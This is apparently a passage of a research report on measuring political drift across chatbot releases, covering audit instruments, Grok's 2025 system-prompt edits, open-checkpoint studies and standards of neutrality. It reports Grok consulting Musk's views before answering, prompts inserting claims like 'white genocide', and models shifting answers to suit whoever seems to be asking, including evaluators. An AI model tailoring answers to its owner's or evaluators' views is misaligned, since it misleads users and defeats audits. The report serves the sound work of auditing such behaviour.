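GPT-5 was more compliant than GPT-4.1 in audits of both refusal and helpfulness. Its refusal rate was lower in AI Watchman, and its helpfulness score was 20 points higher in the series by Phan and colleagues. But by GPT-5.2, the helpfulness score in the same series had dropped from 86.8% to 50.8%, so a comparison that ended in the summer of 2025 would have suggested a trend that soon reversed.

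Most of the evidence suggests that models have moved slightly to the right politically, from a starting point on the left. The studies that found this shift are not fully independent, because two used the same 62 statements and a third came from largely the same team as one of those two. All of these studies could also be measuring caution, which moves a left-leaning score to the right. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found GPT-5.2 further left, so the direction remains uncertain for OpenAI's models.

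Grok is a clearer case, because the change in its answers depended on the user's politics, which greater caution would not explain. Timoneda also cites 2025 work by Thompson and colleagues, which found that xAI had moved Grok's answers on a fixed set of questions to the right.

Differences between instruments are large enough to explain most of the conflicts. Phan and colleagues put Anthropic's paired prompts to some of the models they had tested with their own:

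| Model | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness, with Anthropic's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 71.5% | 53% |

The three models score close together on helpfulness consistency, but Grok is far behind on even-handedness. The two measures use different prompts and scoring. Despite its name, helpfulness consistency averages the helpfulness of individual answers without comparing the two sides. The even-handedness test measures whether both sides get comparable treatment, so a model that often helps only one side scores much lower on it. A new release could easily rise on one measure and fall on the other.

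The type of question matters as much. Timoneda cites a 2026 study by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. The answer format can also change the apparent size of an effect. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped loaded terms in questions to three closed models, the shift in position ranged across models from 0.16 to 1.01 points in multiple-choice answers and from 0.25 to 0.36 points in free text.

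Models also adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking, so a new release might answer a questionnaire differently only because it predicts that researchers want different answers, while ordinary users notice no change.

### What the audits measured

The table shows which parts of an answer each audit could have seen change:

| Audit | Versions | Stance | Refusal | Tone | Vocabulary | Frames |
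|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues | Two OpenAI models | Yes | No | Strength of agreement | No | No |
| Aksoy and colleagues | Four OpenAI models | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| "Turning right?" | Several ChatGPT models | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | Three OpenAI models | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *Changing Tunes* | Models from three companies, 36 weeks | Yes | No | Hedging | No | No |
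| Dai and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek | No | Yes | No | No | Only in reasons for refusing |
| Phan and colleagues | 23 releases from four companies | No | As part of helpfulness | Yes | As part of one score | Evenness, not which frames |
| Timoneda | Two Grok releases | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

None of these audits codes which frames a model uses on an issue across three or more releases. Phan and colleagues come closest. Their judge considers framing in all 23 releases but reduces each pair of answers to one verdict. Fan and colleagues cover three generations of four model lines, but they test truthfulness, fairness and safety rather than framing. The audits therefore cannot show whether models have begun to present immigration more as a public cost, or to blame different people for it.

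Researchers could start to fill this gap with existing model answers. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen and colleagues examined change over time only through embeddings, so coders could still apply a codebook to the stored answers. The answers cover less than four months, and each stops after about 100 words, so the considerations models put last are often missing.

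## Finding the cause of a change and judging whether it matters

An evaluator might show that release E presents immigrants as a public cost more often than release A does. The company may have trained the model to do this, but the shift could also come from a line in the system prompt, newer text in the training data, or a general change in style. An evaluator who knows the cause still has to judge whether the change is a fault and whether it is large enough to affect anyone.

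### Rival causes and a check for each

| Possible cause | Check | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Recent events | Turn search off and use time-independent questions | The shift shrinks or disappears |
| A new system prompt | Run the old and new prompts on the same model | The shift follows the prompt |
| Routing or silent replacement | Save the model names and test the model's identity | Answers to unrelated prompts change on the same day |
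| Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot | Question an open model at each stage of its training | The shift appears between two stages |
| General style | Use control topics | The shift is as large on rinsing rice |

The first check does not rule out newer training data as the cause. A model trained on text up to 2026 has learned how people in 2026 write about older events, so its account of a 1986 amnesty may change even with search off. Outsiders usually can't separate the effect of newer data from that of post-training, because a new release tends to change both.

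Causes can also combine. In this invented example, a company changes its chatbot's model and system prompt on the same day. The figures are the shares of answers that put public cost first:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Release D | 30% | 35% |
| Release E | 33% | 50% |

The new prompt alone adds 5 points and the new model alone adds 3, but together they add 20. The other 12 points appear only when release E runs with the new prompt, so neither change alone accounts for them. Without testing all four combinations of model and prompt, the evaluator could only say that the whole update caused the change.

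Identity checks need good records. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) sent 36,000 requests for GPT-5.4 mini through the intermediary OpenRouter. Their records show that 18 of them went to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, instead of OpenAI, which is too few to matter.

### Grok's system prompt in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI publishes system prompts for its chatbot Grok, so outsiders can test their effects. Several edits in 2025 drew attention:

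- In February, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI cofounder blamed an employee's unapproved edit, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.
- In May, an employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa. Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled it.
- In early July, the prompt told Grok to be "politically incorrect". It also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported.

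The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the Times ran the prompt check from the table above. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through the API, using system prompts from different dates. Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May 16 prompt, but with a July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

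FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times article as reporting that, by July 11, the edits had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. An average score could therefore have hidden much of the change.

A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. The Decoder concludes that the slant in the public version was a deliberate editorial choice. The experiment is good evidence that the prompts changed the answers, but it can't show that xAI intended every effect, and the moves to the left suggest that some were unintended.

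The public chatbot was harder to interpret because xAI also unveiled a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. Differences between Grok's answers at the start and end of that week might have reflected a different model as well as different prompts. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reported that Grok 4 also frequently consulted Musk's positions before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) gave xAI's explanation that the model inferred from questions such as "What do you think?" that it should agree with Musk or the company, and then searched for Musk's posts. Turning search off would have hidden this behaviour without revealing its cause.

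An evaluator may also want to detect a prompt change without seeing the prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested a method for this by comparing Grok 4's real system prompt with a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest the method works on long commercial prompts, although the experiment used only one altered prompt.

Most changes are harder to explain. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated liberal users on abortion but Grok 4.3 did not, and could not tell whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of training.

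### *Value Drifts*: following stances through training

To study post-training, researchers need open models whose intermediate stages they can prompt. Post-training often consists of fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training, in which it learns from pairs of answers, one of which is labeled better.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, investigated when in this process a model acquires its stances. They trained four Llama and Qwen base models, saving copies called checkpoints along the way. Each checkpoint answered 550 questions five times, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

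They used two measures:

drift magnitude = average probability of a stance at the end of a training phase − its probability at the start

drift time = training steps until that probability comes close to its highest or lowest value / all steps in the phase

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of the extreme value.

Fine-tuning changed stances quickly, and the direction depended on the training examples. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first 9% of the training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. The datasets leaned the same way as the models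 trained on them. Among the examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers usually choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it opinions.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference training. PPO rewards good answers but penalizes the model for moving far from its fine-tuned version. DPO learns directly from the pairs. SimPO does too, but largely stops adjusting once the better answer is ahead by a set margin. They used ordinary preference data first, then artificial pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. These are some of the changes in probability on immigration:

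| Preference data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs: change in support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Pairs that reward support: change in support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Pairs that reward opposition: change in opposition | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |

The paper describes the drift from ordinary preference pairs as minimal to none. That description seems too strong, because support for action on climate change rose by 0.27 with SimPO, more than support for immigration rose when the Llama model was fine-tuned on Alpaca. The paper's broader finding still holds for these models. Fine-tuning set most of the stances, and preference training could change them a great deal when the two answers in a pair clearly disagreed.

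The study gives only suggestive evidence about framing, because it measured stance alone and its "neutral" label includes refusals. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% avoided the question and 38% gave a balanced answer.

The answers in ordinary preference pairs differed mainly in length, tone and style rather than in stance, which suggests that preference training could change a model's wording without changing its stance. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* is consistent with this. When continuing scientific abstracts, a Llama base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the chatbot made from it used the word 51.4 times per million. People slightly preferred abstracts rich in such words, by 52.4% to 47.6%. The chatbot had gone through fine-tuning as well as preference training, so this comparison can't show which stage changed its vocabulary.

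The design of *Value Drifts* would suit a study of framing. Each checkpoint generated 250 answers on immigration, and coders could apply a framing codebook to these answers instead of the three stance labels.

### Work on open checkpoints in 2026

Nobody seems to have done this yet. The closest example is a single prompt in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), in which a model had to complete a sentence about the proper role of government. The base model wrote about protecting rights and providing education, as a civics textbook might. After fine-tuning, it wrote that "some legislators are trying to force all Americans into socialism". One prompt can illustrate a change in framing, but it can't show how common the change is.

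Other studies of related behaviour disagree about where political leanings begin. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made seven base models and their chatbot versions choose which of two countries had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before post-training, but afterwards its odds of favouring China were about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved in the direction that Bladon and Bent associated with the developer's country or region, though a split at least this uneven would happen by chance one time in eight.

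Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found political leanings earlier in training. The datasets they studied contained 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with the models' stances at 0.88, and most of the base models already showed this pattern. But eight issues is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't prove that the documents caused the models' stances.

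The two results are compatible, because a base model could learn its stance on welfare from web text and acquire a preference between countries later. Bladon and Bent also concede that base models may have leanings that a forced choice does not reveal.

AlDahoul and Zaki used a stronger design for isolating the effect of post-training. They compared two chatbots built on the same Llama base model, one with Meta's post-training and the other with the open Tülu 3 recipe. The models judged whether social media posts were true, while the poster's job varied. Tülu 3 made the model doubt people in lower-status jobs more, by about 0.8 percentage points, while Meta's recipe did not.

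They also varied details that should not matter, such as star signs and favourite colours. Training changed the reactions to these details too, so the researchers counted the effect of a job only if it was clearly larger than the effects of these details. In another model with a similar recipe, they traced the new suspicion to fine-tuning. They searched all 866,138 fine-tuning conversations but could not identify which ones caused it.

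A developer could have the same difficulty explaining a shift on immigration. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the opinions of Democrats or Republicans. When they used these models to train others, the political preference carried over even though the training material had no explicit opinion questions. A developer who searched that material for "immigrant" might therefore find nothing.

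Preferences could also persist from one release to the next. A second round of fine-tuning on balanced opinions removed an existing preference, but DPO on the same opinions left most of it in place. These preferences were measured with multiple-choice answers, so the results don't show whether frames persist in the same way.

Open checkpoints have two other limits. The first is that a checkpoint's label can mislead. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) notes that the main released version of one OLMo base model was not the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, so finding a suitable checkpoint required comparing the models' weights.

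The other limit is that commercial models may go through training that open ones lack. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested whether adding "right?" to a question makes models more agreeable. Recent leading models resisted this effect, but none of the open models did at any stage of training. The study suggests that leading models may have an extra training step, which researchers cannot identify from open checkpoints.

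### Three standards of neutrality

Whether a change is a fault depends on the standard used to judge it, even when the cause is known. At least three standards are in use.

Equal treatment is the easiest to test because the evaluator does not have to know which side is right. If a model writes a strong case for legalization, it should write an equally strong case against it. Anthropic's paired prompts test for this, and developers can also train for it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) created 3,240 new pairs in the same categories to try to make a small model more even-handed. The main objection is that two sides do not always have equally good evidence. A model that gave climate science and climate change denial equal space would misinform its readers.

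Others would measure a model against experts. Timoneda does this for climate change, on a scale where 10 matches the scientific consensus. Grok averaged 9.6 when given no information about the user and 6.8 with strongly sceptical users, which is a loss of accuracy by this standard. The standard works less well for words that contain a value judgement. Experts can say what legalization would cost, but not whether cost matters more than keeping families together. Experts also use different terms. American immigration statutes use "alien", while many social scientists write "undocumented".

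A third group would ask readers whether an answer is fair. If Democrats and Republicans both think it is, neither the evaluator nor the company has imposed its own idea of the centre. But readers can be wrong about facts, and an answer that pleases most of them may offend the people it describes.

Suppose that "undocumented" falls from 75% to 50% of a model's uses of "undocumented" and "illegal immigrant". The targets in this table are invented:

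| Standard | Target | Verdict on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Each side's term half the time | Correction |
| Expert usage | "Undocumented" 90% of the time, as in research articles | Bias |
| Acceptance by readers | The mix that readers in both parties rate as fair, here 50% | Correction |

The third verdict would probably change if the evaluator asked only immigrants and their children, who reacted against the term "illegal" in Merolla and colleagues' survey experiment.

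Evaluators cannot choose between these standards by measurement. They should first describe the change in words, then name the standard behind any verdict. It is best to choose the standard before seeing the results, because otherwise they could count almost any shift as an improvement or a fault.

### What readers notice

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes the largest test of the third standard, a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, raters saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models from seven of the eight companies.

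Readers also perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated close to neutral on average. They ranked xAI's models second for left-leaning slant, in a study published before the prompt edits of July 2025.

One answer that readers considered left-leaning said that the United States should abolish the death penalty and did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Readers may have reacted to these omissions or only to the open opposition to the death penalty. The study is therefore good evidence that people notice slant, but weaker evidence that they notice framing when the stance stays the same. It also did not test whether people would notice a slow change across releases. An evaluator could test both by showing readers unlabelled answers from releases A and E, using only answers that take no side.

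When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers found the answers less slanted and trusted them more. The answers also used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often. A release could therefore get a better rating by adding such words without changing the frame. Hall says that what readers consider neutral may not be correct, and that neutrality can favour the status quo.

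Repeating such a survey for every release would be expensive. Hall said in 2025 that models could not yet predict readers' perceptions accurately, so researchers would have to show that a judge model can do this before using it instead.

### From a shift in wording to an effect on readers

No one seems to have given people answers from successive releases and measured whether their opinions differ afterwards. The best evidence on how model text affects opinions comes from experiments with stronger treatments. Timoneda cites work by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and other experiments in which models changed people's preferences between candidates. Models argued a case in these conversations, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of replacing one noun or moving a sentence on cost to the top. Experiments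 on human-written text suggest that framing has modest effects when readers see both sides.

Even a tiny effect can add up when hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, as people often argue, but someone has to measure that effect first. If a new wording turned 0.1% of readers against legalization, it would turn 1,000 people in every million. The total would be zero if the wording had no effect, however many people read it.

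Effects that small are very hard to measure. If half of readers support legalization, an experiment would need about 39,000 readers for each release to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point, and nearly 4 million to detect a difference of 0.1 points. A typical experiment with a few hundred readers can't show whether such an effect exists.

Scale also multiplies benefits. Ceron and colleagues cite research estimating that about 13% of eligible British voters may have used conversational AI to inform their choices. Using it improved their political knowledge about as much as web searches did. The harm from a frame also depends on what people would have read instead. Someone who would otherwise have read only a partisan website might still get a more balanced view from release E.

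There are still good reasons for concern. When one widely used model changes, all its users can be influenced in the same direction at once, whereas the slants of many newspapers may partly cancel out. Repetition could also strengthen a weak effect, as the Associated Press's change of wording in 2013 suggests. A useful experiment would therefore have people use one release or the other for several weeks, and measure both whom they blame for the problem and what policy they support, because a frame can change whom people blame without changing the policy they support.

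### How to word a finding

A finding should name the questions, the versions and the measure, and give the uncertainty. For the invented series, with its 40 prompts and paired results, it might read:

> Release E presented immigrants as a cost to taxpayers or services in 42% of its answers, compared with 30% for release A, a difference of 12 percentage points (95% interval: 4 to 20). Each release answered each of 40 English prompts about legal status ten times. Releases B, C and D fell between A and E. Neither A nor E took a side on legalization. Both ran through the API without web search or a system prompt, so those cannot explain the difference. The cause could be newer training data, post-training or both. This study did not measure effects on readers.

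"The company is moving its model to the right" would be a worse summary because it describes a change in framing as a political shift, and implies that the company intended it and that the next release will continue it. Calling Release E biased would also require a standard, such as equal treatment.

AlDahoul and Zaki set a good example by stating that the effect they found is smaller than one percentage point and belongs to one training recipe, not to post-training in general. They also report that none of seven commercial models expressed more doubt about people in lower-status jobs. In the invented case, if the developer released checkpoints and the public-cost frame became more common during fine-tuning, the evaluator could identify fine-tuning as the source, though perhaps not the examples responsible.
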